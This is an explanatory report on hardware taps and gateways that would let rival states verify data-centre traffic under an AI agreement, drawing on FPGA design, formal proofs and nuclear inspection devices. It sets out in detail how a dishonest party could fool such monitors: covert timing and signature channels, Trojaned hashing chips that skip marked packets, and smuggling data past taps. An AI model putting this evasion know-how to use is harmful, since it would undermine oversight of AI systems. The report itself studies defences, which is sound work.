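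## Does keeping the device's operations simple make it checkable?

A tap made of genuine parts still produces false evidence if the circuit in its FPGA is faulty or malicious. Supporters argue that a tap's job is simple enough for both sides to check its circuit completely. They are right about hashing and probably right about reading packet headers, but their argument is less convincing for signing, very fast optical links, and active taps that rewrite traffic.

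| Job | What it involves | Share of a KU15P at 400 gigabits per second | Who can check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive | Turning light into bits | None of the configurable logic, because the transceiver and fixed parts of the FPGA do this | Anyone with a second receiver on the same fibre |
| Find packet boundaries | Reading the headers that direct packets between machines | 5–10% | The prover at once, the verifier later for sampled traffic |
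| Hash | Computing a 256-bit fingerprint of each group of packets | About 13% | The prover at once, the verifier later for sampled traffic |
| Sign | Applying a secret key to the hash | Not in Cankaya's estimate | Anyone can test a signature, but only a holder of the key can make one |
| Forward | Sending out the hashes and, in an active tap, the traffic too | Not in Cankaya's estimate | Either side, by splitting the light |

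The sizes come from Cankaya, who has in mind the hash function SHA-3, a US standard since 2015. In its 256-bit version, SHA-3 takes in 1,088 bits at a time and mixes them into an internal state of 1,600 bits, using 24 nearly identical rounds of simple bit operations. One such circuit handles about 34 gigabits per second and takes up some 5,500 logic cells, the small configurable blocks of an FPGA. Twelve copies handle

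12 × 34 ≈ 410 gigabits per second

and fill about 66,000 of the KU15P's 522,720 cells. With header reading added, the total stays below a quarter of the chip. The figures are approximate, since the hashing speed comes from an older type of FPGA.

The twelve hashing circuits are copies, so checkers need to understand only one. Header reading and the circuitry that distributes packets among the copies probably need most of the attention. Header reading takes 26,000 to 52,000 cells by the same estimate, five to ten times as many as one hashing circuit. A flaw in the distribution circuitry could drop a whole group of packets without making any hash incorrect.

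### What the parties gain from simplicity

A tap like this needs no software, so it can be built as a fixed circuit. Such a circuit runs no instructions, so an attacker can't use a malformed packet to exploit a programming error and make it run theirs, as they could with a computer's processor. In the system overview, Cankaya proposes a tap that reads only the outer headers and never interprets the content, which leaves an outside attacker very little to exploit.

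A passive tap could be simpler if it hashed the raw bit stream without looking for packets. But the prover must later produce exactly the data that the tap hashed, and data centres don't normally keep packet headers. According to Cankaya, keeping them roughly triples the storage needed. The alternative is networking software that recreates every packet bit for bit, which ordinary operating systems don't do. An active tap has to find packet boundaries, because cutting packets in the wrong place would cripple the connection.

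With a simpler tap, the verifier knows less about what it is sampling. The verifier can use the prover's index to choose samples, and the closed evaluation facility checks the index when it examines them. Larger computers then do the difficult work of reassembling and interpreting the traffic, but they process only the samples and don't need to work quickly.

Simplicity also makes formal verification practical, because the specification for a passive tap could be short. The tap must include every incoming packet in exactly one hash, in order of arrival, and output only correct hashes and their signatures. The specification has to cover every packet because a circuit that skips marked packets can still hash all the others correctly.

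Cankaya cites FPGA designs that read packet headers at 686 gigabits per second and at more than a terabit per second, and separate work that produced formally verified cryptographic circuits. Cankaya expects a tap's header reading to be much simpler than either, but does not name a design that is both fast enough and formally verified. Cankaya considers it an open question whether a verified circuit without software could also handle encrypted web connections. The protocols for these connections have many possible states, so the simple tap depends on the data centre decrypting traffic before it reaches the link.

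A given set of packets has only one correct hash, so the prover, which has the same packets, can recompute every hash as it leaves the device without knowing anything about the chip that made it. The verifier does not have the packets and has to wait for its samples before it can check the hashes. The prover can also test whether a signature is valid, but cannot recompute it without the secret key. Signing is the only job of a passive tap that depends on a secret, so it needs the most protection.

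### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most products. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write machine-checkable proofs, which should bring the cost down.

Such a proof is especially useful between rival states because its origin hardly matters. A Chinese engineer can check a proof written by an American AI model without trusting the model or the company behind it. The engineer runs the proof through a proof checker, a comparatively small program that tests every step, and each government can write its own. People on both sides still have to read the specification, because a proof of the wrong property is useless, but reading it should be manageable for a passive tap.

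Many machine-checked results about programs apply only to inputs up to a fixed size. A tap runs for years, so its proof would have to cover traffic of any length. But hashing and header reading are small, regular tasks, and the work of proving them correct is unlikely to delay a treaty.

### From the proven design to the delivered device

A proof covers the design, but the verifier depends on a physical device. Software has to translate the design into a configuration file for the FPGA, somebody has to load that file, and the chip has to carry it out correctly. Verified translation tools can cover the first step, but a proof about the design can't rule out a different file in the memory chip or a Trojan in the silicon, and even inspection with a microscope may miss the Trojan.

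Testing the finished device covers all these layers at once, though less thoroughly. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this approach on a radiation detector of the kind inspectors might use on nuclear warheads. Before handing over the detector, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings and records the results. When it comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and compares the results.

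In one simulated attack, the host removed a tenth of a warhead's nuclear material and made the detector count a tenth of the radiation events twice, but only during inspection hours. The malicious code replaced functions in a standard software library and left the measuring program unchanged, so a check of that program would have found nothing. The random tests exposed both kinds of tampering the team tried.

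The method should work even better on a tap. Vavrek and colleagues needed statistics to decide whether two results differed because radiation is random, but two untampered taps give identical hashes for identical packets. A tap without a clock also can't easily detect when it is being inspected, which is another reason to leave the time stamps to the parties. Replaying tests can catch crude tampering and many faults, but would probably miss a carefully hidden trigger, because random packets would almost never contain the secret mark that sets off a Trojan.

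### The receiver and the active warden

Cankaya cites the signal processor in the transceiver as evidence against the claim that a tap is simple. Fast links send two bits with each pulse of light by using four levels of brightness. At more than 50 billion pulses a second, neighbouring pulses blur together, and the processor has to undo the blurring before it can tell the levels apart. This task makes the processor far more complicated than a hashing circuit.

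Slower links avoid most of this problem. Links at 10 gigabits per second normally use only two light levels, bright and dark, and need a much simpler receiver. Cankaya estimates the north-south traffic of one 256-chip unit at just under 0.8 gigabits per second, well within the capacity of such a link. The simplest tap would therefore monitor a single unit over a slow link, although a large data centre would need hundreds of these taps. A slow link would not be enough if traffic were much heavier than expected. When calculating costs, Cankaya allows for traffic a hundred times the estimate, which would be 77 gigabits per second.

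An active warden, which removes places where messages could be hidden, is harder to simplify. When two computers open a connection, each picks a random starting number for counting the data it sends. That number could carry a hidden message, so the warden has to replace it. The replacement must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess it may be able to hijack the connection. From then on, the warden has to shift the count in every packet sent on that connection by the same amount, and reverse the shift in the replies.

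The warden needs a record of every open connection. Cankaya assumes 10,000 requests a second for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If each request opened its own connection for half a minute, the warden would have to keep 300,000 records at once. How it handles a packet depends on what happened earlier, so a proof has to cover full connection tables, lost packets and connections that never close properly. Engineers can prove that a device handles these cases correctly, but the specification would be much longer than for a passive tap, and both sides would have more trouble agreeing that it was complete.

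### Thirty years of nuclear inspection devices

Researchers in nuclear arms control have been trying to build simple, trustworthy electronics for much longer. Inspectors may need to confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead, but the radiation that would show this also reveals secrets of the design. An information barrier is a device that measures the radiation and displays only "pass" or "fail". *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) points out that verification then depends on the electronics, where a hidden function could leak secrets to the inspectors or pass fake warheads.

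The host, who owns the warhead, is in the prover's position and must be sure that the device leaks nothing. The inspector is in the verifier's position and must be sure that the result is real. These needs conflict. Vavrek and colleagues call the host's examination of the device a prime opportunity for tampering. The inspector might want to take the device apart after the measurement, but the host has good reason to refuse because the device has by then held secret data. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that after thirty years of research nobody had demonstrated a device that satisfied both sides.

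Most of the earlier projects aimed for simplicity, but according to Kütt and Glaser, few achieved it. One American system used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. Its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser's own team built a device in 2015 that ran Linux on a chip with a proprietary design. Each of these choices made development easier but gave the other side more to check.

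Their next device used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long. It sorts gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and compares the totals with those from a reference object. Each measurement takes two to three minutes. The program clearly distinguished a reference source from the same source with a little radioactive caesium added, in a test with 150 measurements of each.

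Kütt and Glaser argue that such limited hardware leaves little room for hidden functions. They also think it implausible that somebody in the 1970s planted a useful backdoor for an inspection device nobody had yet imagined. This is the strongest form of the commodity argument, but it works only if the chip is really old. Factories still make the 6502, so an inspector would have to rule out a modern chip in an old case. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine the chip with high-resolution X-rays or to confirm its age, but had not yet done either. A separate chip converts the detector's pulses into numbers for the processor, and it needs checking too, like the transceiver in a tap.

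Network taps cannot use the same approach because they handle far more data. The Apple typically processes 2,000 gamma rays a second at eight bits each, or 16,000 bits per second. A tap on a 400-gigabit-per-second link has to handle 25 million times as much.

Other researchers have avoided digital chips altogether. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, built a device from about 500 separate components, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray, test or cut open one by one. It counts only the neutrons that arrive within agreed time intervals, and a row of lights shows the total. Only 15 of the components carry the sensitive signal. In a trial, the device reliably distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still substitute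 a malicious component in the factory or in transit, and they have not yet worked out how to check the detector, its power supply or the cables.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes comparing objects with detectors that contain no electronics. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) presents a passive sensor, developed because attackers can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor and extract its keys. Researchers are also still working on electronic devices, and *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes a reprogrammable one whose hardware and firmware arrive separately, similar to configuring an FPGA after manufacture. In a network tap, only the glass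 splitter is as easy to inspect as the non-electronic detectors, and any part that hashes must be digital.

In practice, rivals have accepted very simple equipment. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could use neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. According to Vavrek and colleagues, inspectors sent their equipment 30 days ahead, the host could partly dismantle it during an eight-hour examination with the inspector present, and the host stored it between visits. To check for tampering, inspectors mostly tested whether the counter responded to a known source of radiation, and hardly anyone examined its built-in software. Vavrek and colleagues attribute this largely to the simplicity of the measurements, which reflected worries about secrecy. They expect a treaty that measures warheads directly to need much stricter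 checks.

A tap's output is easier to check than an information barrier's. Untampered taps produce identical hashes of the same packets, and the verifier can have the data behind a hash examined years later on a different machine. With an information barrier, the inspector never sees the data behind the result, and radiation measurements of the same warhead differ slightly even without tampering. The nuclear record is therefore strong evidence against relying on one box that both sides trust, but much weaker evidence against a tap whose output both sides can check.

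### Where does "no accepted method" come from?

Cankaya twice sums up the nuclear experience with a quotation, attributed to "one review", that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link beside it in the system overview leads to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016), which is a research paper rather than a review. It proposes protecting warhead secrets with a physical kind of hash that needs neither electronics nor software, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of electronics, though that doesn't make them wrong.

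Later work mostly supports them. Vavrek and colleagues, who want to improve electronic devices rather than replace them, still called authenticating those devices an open problem in 2024. But Vavrek also co-wrote the 2016 paper, and Danagoulian co-wrote both that paper and the 2026 study of the analogue device, so the agreement is less independent than it looks. Kütt and Glaser, who worked elsewhere, did come to a similar view.

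Kowitt and colleagues go further, stating that current inspection techniques cannot confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres in size. This is a fair description for a chip that has to stay in service, but too pessimistic for one that inspectors may destroy. In the microscope trial in Bochum, researchers found nearly all the changes they looked for, including some in newer chips with smaller transistors, although they had a trusted layout for comparison.

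The quotation also describes a stricter standard than a tap has to meet. Nobody needs to prove that a tap is free of vulnerabilities if the other side would probably notice anyone exploiting them. But the verifier needs this to be true of every attack that matters, including the omission of marked packets, which the prover has no reason to report.

### Which hash and which signature?

A tap can work exactly as designed and still produce worthless evidence if its cryptography is weak. SHA-3 looks like a sound choice of hash because cryptographers have studied it in public since 2008, and no practical attack on the full function is publicly known.

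The prover gains the most from a weak hash, because it could prepare two sets of packets with the same hash, send one through the tap and show the verifier the other. With a sound 256-bit hash, finding such a pair takes about 2^128 attempts. A computer that made a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

To exploit two pieces of data with the same hash, the prover has to find them before the traffic crosses the tap. If somebody discovers a way to make such pairs in 2030, the hashes recorded in 2027 will still be good evidence, because finding new data to match an existing hash is much harder. For example, researchers could produce matching pairs for the old hash function MD5 from 2004, but for at least two decades afterwards nobody published a practical way to match a given hash. The greater danger to an agreement is a weakness that the prover already knows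 about and the verifier does not.

After Dual EC, a Chinese verifier monitoring American data centres would have reason to distrust an American assurance that SHA-3 is sound, even though European cryptographers designed SHA-3 and it won an open competition.

A weak signature would cause trouble sooner but do less lasting damage. A prover that could forge the tap's signature might replace hashes on their way to the verifier. But once the verifier has a genuine hash, it remains useful even if the signature scheme is later broken, so the parties can change to a new scheme without losing their old records.

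Post-quantum signatures are meant to withstand quantum computers, but both schemes that NIST standardised in 2024 allow many valid signatures for the same message. A compromised tap could therefore hide stolen data in its choice of signature, as in the missile-counting scheme that Simmons examined. The older RSA scheme allows only one valid signature per message if the parties fix the format. There is no publicly known practical attack on its common 2,048-bit version with an ordinary computer, but a large quantum computer would break it.

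Signing less often reduces this problem. Cankaya raises the possibility of signing only a summary hash that covers many earlier ones. If the tap signed one summary an hour and each signature could hide 200 bits, it could leak 4,800 bits a day. Signing every hash in the earlier example could leak about 2.5 million bits a second. But two signatures could still leak a 256-bit encryption key. The parties could also do without signatures if they guarded the fibre from the tap to the verifier closely enough, but they would then depend entirely on the guards.

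A flaw in the cryptography is also harder to repair in a simple tap. Internet companies can replace a weak algorithm with a software update, but nobody can reprogram this kind of tap in service. If the hash or the signature failed, somebody would have to open or replace every tap, up to 11,250 worldwide by the earlier estimate, and each replacement would give an attacker another chance to tamper with the hardware.

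As a precaution, the device could include two hash functions from the start, such as SHA-3 and China's national standard, SM3. A dishonest prover would then need two sets of packets that match under both functions at once, which is at least as hard as defeating the stronger one. More than three-quarters of the KU15P is free, so there should be room for the second function. But each side would have another circuit to verify, and the link to the verifier would carry twice as many random-looking bits.

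## Can each side check a device it does not trust?

Cankaya and colleagues designed their Secure Gateway Device so that the prover can recompute every hash. Each side installs processors that only it trusts, and glass splitters give each side a copy of what the other's processors send. The design protects the prover's secrets well but does less for the verifier, which still depends on its own hashing chip.

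### From the packet to the verifier

When a chatbot's answer leaves the data centre, its packets first pass through an active warden, which holds them for about ten milliseconds before it releases them. The payloads also go to a hashing chip that belongs to the verifier. Each finished hash then takes this route:

1. The hashing chip sends the hash out as light on a fibre.
2. A splitter divides the light. One branch goes to the prover's checking computer, which hashes its own copy of the packets and compares the results.
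3. The other branch goes to a re-sender, which the prover controls. It turns the light into bits, waits for the next fixed sending time and sends the bits on with its own laser.
4. A second splitter returns a copy of the re-sent light to the verifier's chip, which compares it with what it sent.
5. The rest of the light travels on to the verifier, and both sides note when the hash arrived.

| Part | Who has to trust it | How the other side checks it |
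|---|---|---|
| Hashing chip | Verifier | The prover recomputes every hash |
| Checking computer | Prover | No check needed, because it sends the verifier nothing |
| Re-sender | Prover | The verifier's chip compares the hashes before and after it |
| Active warden | Neither side | Both sides compare the packets before and after it |
| Two random-number devices | Each side trusts its own | Each commits to its numbers before it sees the other's |
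| Splitters, one-way parts and fibres | Both sides | Both can inspect them |

The re-sender guards against a malicious chip that could hide a message in the timing of correct hashes, or in properties of the light that an ordinary receiver ignores, such as small shifts in wavelength. For a link of one gigabit per second with full-sized packets, Cankaya quotes a maximum of 81,913 hidden bits per second from timing alone. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about three years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take three milliseconds. The re-sender removes both signals because it passes on only the bits and chooses the sending times itself.

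A splitter lets the prover see a leak but not stop it, and a single false hash can contain a whole key. The re-sender already stores hashes briefly, so the prover could make it hold each one until the checking computer has approved it. Cankaya and colleagues do not spell this out for the gateway, but they do want all outputs from the closed evaluation facility compared before any leave. Holding hashes back would let the prover block evidence from reaching the verifier, although the verifier would notice the missing hashes.

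### Random numbers that neither side chooses

The warden can fill some header fields with fixed values, such as zeros for padding. Others, such as the starting number of a connection, have to be unpredictable. The prover could hide messages in these numbers if it picked them, and the verifier could use them to send its own messages or interfere with the prover's connections if it did the picking.

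Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol, a standard method in cryptography. Each side's device picks a number and gives the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the devices reveal their numbers, and each checks that the other's number matches its hash. They then combine the two numbers by XOR, which compares them bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the prover picked 1011 and the verifier picked 0110, the result is

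1011 XOR 0110 = 1101

The result is random as long as at least one side picks at random and neither sees the other's number before choosing. A prover that saw 0110 first could get any result it wanted. To produce 0001, for instance, it would pick 0111. The hashes prevent this by fixing both choices before either is revealed. Real devices would commit to long random values, or whole lists of them, because anyone could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one matched.

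The side that reveals last learns the result slightly early and could refuse to continue if it dislikes the result. But the other side would see the refusal, and refusing would throw away a whole list of numbers for very little gain.

The devices prepare a list of random numbers in bulk so that no packet has to wait. Replacing one 16-bit port number and one 32-bit starting number for each of 10,000 new connections a second would use only 60 kilobytes of random numbers a second. The warden has to take the numbers from the list in order. If the next number is 41,337 and a customer's computer chose port 5001, the warden changes 5001 to 41,337 on the way in and changes it back in the reply. Both sides have the list and can see the traffic entering and leaving the warden, so either can tell if the warden used a different number.

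This check creates a risk because the verifier's device inside the data centre has the numbers before the warden uses them. Anyone outside who obtained the list of numbers could try to hijack the prover's connections, so the safeguards on the hash link must also keep the list inside the building.

Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic, and a prover that chose the encryption keys freely could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues suggest generating those keys by coin flip as well. The verifier's device would then have the keys, but this lets it read no more than it could if the traffic were unencrypted.

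### When the chips fail

Suppose the verifier's hashing chip is malicious and sends a stolen key in place of a hash. The prover's checking computer immediately detects the mismatch. If the re-sender holds each hash until it passes the check, the verifier receives nothing in that hash's place and sees a gap. If the re-sender forwards hashes without waiting, the verifier gets the key, but the prover gets proof of a false hash. If the chip instead sends correct hashes and hides the key in their timing, the hashes pass the check, but the re-sender delivers them on schedule, which removes the hidden signal.

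A malicious re-sender threatens the verifier because the prover might use it to replace a genuine hash with the hash of invented data. If the verifier later asked for the data behind that hash, the prover could supply the invented data and it would match. The verifier's chip can detect the swap through the second splitter, because the hash that comes back differs from the one it sent. The verifier outside the building can't tell from the hash alone, since a false hash looks like any other string of bits. If the chip also signs its hashes, the false one fails the signature check. If the re-sender drops a hash instead of changing it, the verifier sees a gap.

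When both chips fail, the outcome depends on the cause. If both simply break down, no hashes leave and both sides know it. They need to have agreed beforehand whether customer traffic also stops, because any traffic that continues will go unrecorded.

The verifier is much worse off if the prover has corrupted the hashing chip through its supply chain. The prover already controls the re-sender. The corrupted chip leaves marked packets out of its hashes, the re-sender forwards those hashes unchanged, and every comparison succeeds, so the verifier sees nothing wrong. Recomputation doesn't help, because only the prover can do it in real time.

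A third state that had corrupted both the hashing chip and the prover's checking computer could send out stolen data without triggering an alarm on either side. The verifier might discover this much later by asking for the data behind one of the false hashes, since no such data would exist.

The verifier therefore still has to secure the supply of its own hashing chip. Cankaya's later overview recommends building each tap from several minimal devices with separate supply chains and comparing their hashes. If an attacker has a one-in-twenty chance of corrupting each chip, its chance of corrupting two is one in four hundred, provided the chips share no supplier or flaw. Two chips on the same link would produce different hashes as soon as one skipped a packet that the other included.

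### An alarm that does not leak

The verifier's chip can detect a swapped hash, but the verifier may be on another continent, and the chip's only link to the outside runs through the prover's re-sender. Cankaya asks but does not answer what alarm channel for reporting a disagreement between the processors would be secure enough against a state.

The prover would object to a separate alarm wire. A malicious chip could raise a false alarm at a chosen second of the day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each alarm could convey

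log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16 bits

and sixteen alarms could leak an encryption key. A limit of one fault a day stretches that leak to more than eight months only if the verifier learns nothing beyond whether a fault occurred that day. The prover would therefore want alarms to go out at a fixed hour and without details.

The chip could instead raise an alarm by going silent. The prover cannot forge the chip's signature, so it cannot hide that the chip has stopped sending. A signed running summary of the hashes would also show whether the prover had dropped one. But a power cut or a broken laser would also stop the signal, and a malicious chip could choose when to go silent, so the parties would have to limit these stoppages like any other fault.

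The alarm matters most for packet headers. The gateway hashes only the payloads, so if the warden lets through a message hidden in a port number, no later check of the hashes will find it. The verifier's chip has to spot the wrong number as the packet passes and raise the alarm, or the prover can keep sending messages this way.

An inspector inside the building could read the alarm directly, and Cankaya raises the possibility of stationing a proxy for the verifier in or near the prover's facility. This would shorten the alarm's path to the verifier, but the prover would have to worry about what the inspector might carry out of the building.

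Even a reliable alarm would not show which side was at fault, because a mismatch between the hashes from the verifier's chip and the prover's computer shows only that one of them is wrong. The closed evaluation facility can hash the data again, but a dishonest prover could supply it with packets that differ from those that crossed the link. The new hash would then support the prover's version. A third party's chip on the same link would be more useful, because it would have recorded its own hash as the packets crossed.

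### Glass, wiring and guards

The check on the re-sender works only if the second splitter is in the right place. If the prover hides another device further along the fibre, the verifier's chip gets back the correct hashes while the verifier receives false ones. A misplaced splitter is as bad as a malicious chip, so both sides have to trust the route of every fibre.

This is still much better than having to trust a chip. A splitter has no electronics, so it has no memory and cannot respond to a secret trigger. A splitter that divides test light correctly should also divide real traffic correctly, unless somebody replaces it. Inspectors mainly have to confirm that the part contains only glass, with no electronics hidden in its housing.

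If inspecting a splitter means destroying it, Cankaya wants staff to be able to replace it quickly, so that either side can send any splitter to a laboratory at short notice. Neither the prover nor the verifier would know in advance which splitters the other would pick.

Splitters copy light but do not control its direction, so the design also uses optical isolators, which let light through one way only. They stop the prover from using its monitoring branch to interfere with the signal to the verifier. An isolator works only for a particular range of wavelengths, so an attacker might try light outside that range. For links that must be strictly one-way, Cankaya therefore proposes a transmitter that cannot receive and a receiver with no laser. The prover can add splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

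Splitting also weakens the light. On the hash link this is a minor problem, because the builders can choose equipment with light to spare. The problem is harder to solve on the fastest links inside a data centre, where engineers are still testing whether receivers can work with the weaker signal.

Cankaya would have the parties constantly watch the taps' cabling, the building's perimeter and everyone who goes in or handles equipment. From time to time, they would also check randomly chosen splitters, isolators and any seals. They would check who made each device, so that nobody could swap the verifier's chip for a copy made by the prover. This last check is hard because a good copy looks the same from outside.

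All of this also assumes that no traffic bypasses the gateway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Cankaya works, has studied this problem separately. Its *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* warns that a prover could plausibly smuggle data past the taps even if every optical cable out of a cluster had one. Neither side's chips would detect this, because they receive only the light in their own fibres.

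### Earlier systems built from untrusted processors

Computer scientists compared the outputs of untrusted machines long before anyone proposed doing so for AI agreements. Cankaya's overview describes several such projects. *N-Variant Systems* describes a system that runs differently built versions of one program on the same input and withholds the output until the versions agree. An attacker then needs a single input that defeats every version at once.

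*SAFER PATH* describes a defense against hardware Trojans in which a small trusted computer manages how a program runs across banks of ordinary commercial processors, any of which might contain a Trojan. The design calls for different kinds of processors, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on a single FPGA. It showed that the coordination works, but not that using different processors keeps Trojans from succeeding. A Trojan in a shared part of that FPGA could have affected all 30 cores.

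TrustGuard places a small chip, called a sentry, between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and releases a result only if the two agree. It leaves the most complicated work, such as scheduling instructions, to the processor, and takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code, which Cankaya considers short enough for formal verification. The researchers tested the system in simulation and built a prototype of the sentry on an FPGA.

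*Secure Outsourcing of Circuit Manufacturing* (Ateniese, Kiayias and colleagues, 2016) describes two mathematical methods for using a chip from an untrusted foundry without letting a Trojan release secrets. In one, the chip produces a proof that its result is correct. The other uses protocols that let several parties compute something together without revealing their inputs to each other.

Each of these hardware projects relies on something the user can trust. *SAFER PATH* has its managing computer and TrustGuard its sentry, while Ateniese and colleagues assume that the chip's design is sound. Rival states have no such common starting point, so the gateway gives each side its own checker. The drawback is that a rejection no longer proves the result wrong, as it did in the older systems with a trusted sentry. If one rival's checker rejects the other's hash, the two sides still have to work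 out which of them is right.

### What engineers have built

The Python simulation of the gateway handles 39 megabits per second, which is far too slow for real use. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would send out at worst about 320,000 megabits per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. For a single unit of 256 AI chips, the gap is only about twentyfold. Dedicated hardware is much faster than Python, so the main limitation is what the simulation cannot test. It can show that the logic is consistent, but not whether a real re-sender removes every hidden signal from the light or whether staff could wire the device correctly while two hostile governments watched.

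There is better evidence for the individual parts. The most advanced active warden so far is a reprogrammed switch that handles links of 100 gigabits per second and tracks up to 200,000 connections at once. A cluster with 300,000 open connections would need more than one of these switches, but at about 200 bytes per connection, the records would take up only 60 megabytes in total.

Cankaya and colleagues also cite Google's Espresso system, in which one ordinary server can process 37 gigabits of network traffic per second in software. They expect a large data centre to use many small wardens of this kind instead of one big one. Google runs Espresso on equipment it controls, so it is evidence of speed but not of security between rivals. Software wardens would also lack some of the protection that fixed circuits are meant to provide in Cankaya's later overview. Both sides would watch the wardens'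 output, but an outside attacker could still exploit a software bug to shut the wardens down.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a first demonstration with one AI server, one gateway built with FPGAs and one verification server. They estimate that a small team could build it in a few months and that the parts would cost less than the salaries.

The hardware engineering firm Amodo Design tested one of the steps on a real 400-gigabit-per-second link and reported the results in *Network Traffic Hashing*. A server with 32 processor cores, using two fast functions, AES-GMAC and SipHash, kept up with nearly the full rate for packets of 1,500 bytes or more. No function kept up with the smallest packets, of 64 bytes. A specialised network processor from Nvidia reached only about 162 gigabits per second, because every packet had to cross its memory twice.

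Both of the fast functions need a secret key, however, which is a problem for a design that relies on recomputation. If only the verifier's chip has the key, the prover cannot recompute the results. If the prover has it too, it can easily construct two different messages with the same AES-GMAC result, and SipHash was not designed to withstand an attacker who knows the key. Revealing the key later would not help, because the prover could then invent new data to match the old results. Amodo Design suggests the key could be an advantage because it makes records harder to forge, but that applies only when the verifier alone checks them.

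The remaining function in the tests, BLAKE3, needs no key and would suit the gateway. On live traffic it reached the full rate only with very large packets of 9,000 bytes. BLAKE3 might do better in the gateway than in tests that hashed each packet separately, because it is faster on long inputs and the gateway hashes packets in groups. SHA-3, which Cankaya prefers for FPGAs, was on Amodo's list of candidates but not in the reported tests.

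Amodo doubts that a full server on every link would be acceptable in a scheme that covers 10,000 links or more, and plans to test an FPGA next. Checking north-south traffic needs far fewer devices. A server could also do the prover's half of the work today. The checking computer belongs to the prover and sends nothing to the verifier, so it can run ordinary software.

Larger trials have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from mid-2026, describes a pilot that the firm is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with a method of re-running AI computations that tolerates small numerical differences. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Neither project's description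 mentions a re-sender, a coin-flip protocol or an active warden that both sides watch.

Taps appear to be progressing more slowly than their supporters would like. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for hashing taps, lists grades from Amodo's status report on the engineering that one verification plan would need. Amodo graded new types of tap "not started" and wardens against side channels "not on track".

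## What would buying, inspecting and guarding the devices involve?

Before anyone installs a treaty tap, the parties have to agree how to buy it, test it and look after it until they scrap it. Strict precautions are practical for the north-south taps of one large data centre, because these need so few chips that the parties can destroy a quarter of them in tests. There are too many taps inside data centres to take the same precautions there.

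The precautions have to change from stage to stage. Rekhi and colleagues point out that hardware Trojans are mainly a risk during design and manufacture, while attempts to read secrets from a chip's power use or emissions are more common once it is in service. No published design covers every stage, so the table combines measures from several proposals and fills the gaps with ordinary precautions.

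| Stage | Main danger | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A supplier learns which chips are for the treaty | Small lots of a common model from several distributors, plus a second model from another maker |
| Selection | One side steers clean chips into the test | Registered serial numbers and a joint random draw |
| Testing | The laboratory misses an alteration or invents one | Both sides examine chips, and some known alterations test the laboratory |
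| Configuration | The chip gets the wrong circuit, or somebody copies its key | Both sides build the file and watch the loading; the chip makes its own key |
| Transport | Somebody swaps in an impostor tap | Escorts from both sides, cameras and seals |
| Service | Somebody opens or replaces a tap | Guards, cameras, seals and surprise removals |
| Repair | The spare contains a Trojan | No repairs on site, only replacement from a sealed stock |
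| Retirement | The chip carries data or a key out of the building | Destruction on site in front of both sides |

### Ordering the parts

At Cankaya's deliberately high prices, the 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers for the north-south taps of a 200,000-GPU site cost

150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

Two FPGAs would be enough without the hundredfold margin for extra traffic. Putting a second FPGA from a different maker on every link as a cross-check would add about $750,000, which is less than 0.01% of the cost of a data centre that costs over $9 billion.

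Buying on the open market hides the chips' purpose, but strangers will have handled them. According to *ZTEE*, published by the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, as many as ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and other steps after it leaves the factory. The buyers can start their own record of who holds each chip only when it reaches them.

### How many chips should the parties destroy?

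*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of notes from a cryptography workshop, explains that a buyer can't convince others that the hardware is sound by testing its own sample, because it may be colluding with the manufacturer. In the joint procedure the notes outline, the parties register every chip in a batch, and a public source of random numbers picks which chips to destroy and then assigns the rest to their buyers. Two rival states could make the draw with the coin-flip protocol from the gateway design. They would have to register the chips first, or one side could swap its altered chips out of the positions picked.

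A later draw covers more of the chips' journey. If the parties mount all the chips on boards, ship them to the data centre and hold the draw there, the test also covers swaps at the board maker and in transit.

Suppose the parties buy 200 FPGAs for a site that needs 150, and dismantle 50 at random. If ten of the 200 contain a Trojan, the attacker escapes only if all ten end up among the 150 that survive. The first has a chance of 150 in 200, the second 149 in 199, and so on. The chance that at least one lands in the sample is therefore

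1 − (150/200 × 149/199 × … × 141/191) ≈ 95%

If the attacker altered only one chip, the chance is 50 in 200, or 25%. Both figures hold only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it opens.

| Altered chips among 200 | Laboratory finds every alteration | Laboratory misses half of them at random | Laboratory cannot see this kind of alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
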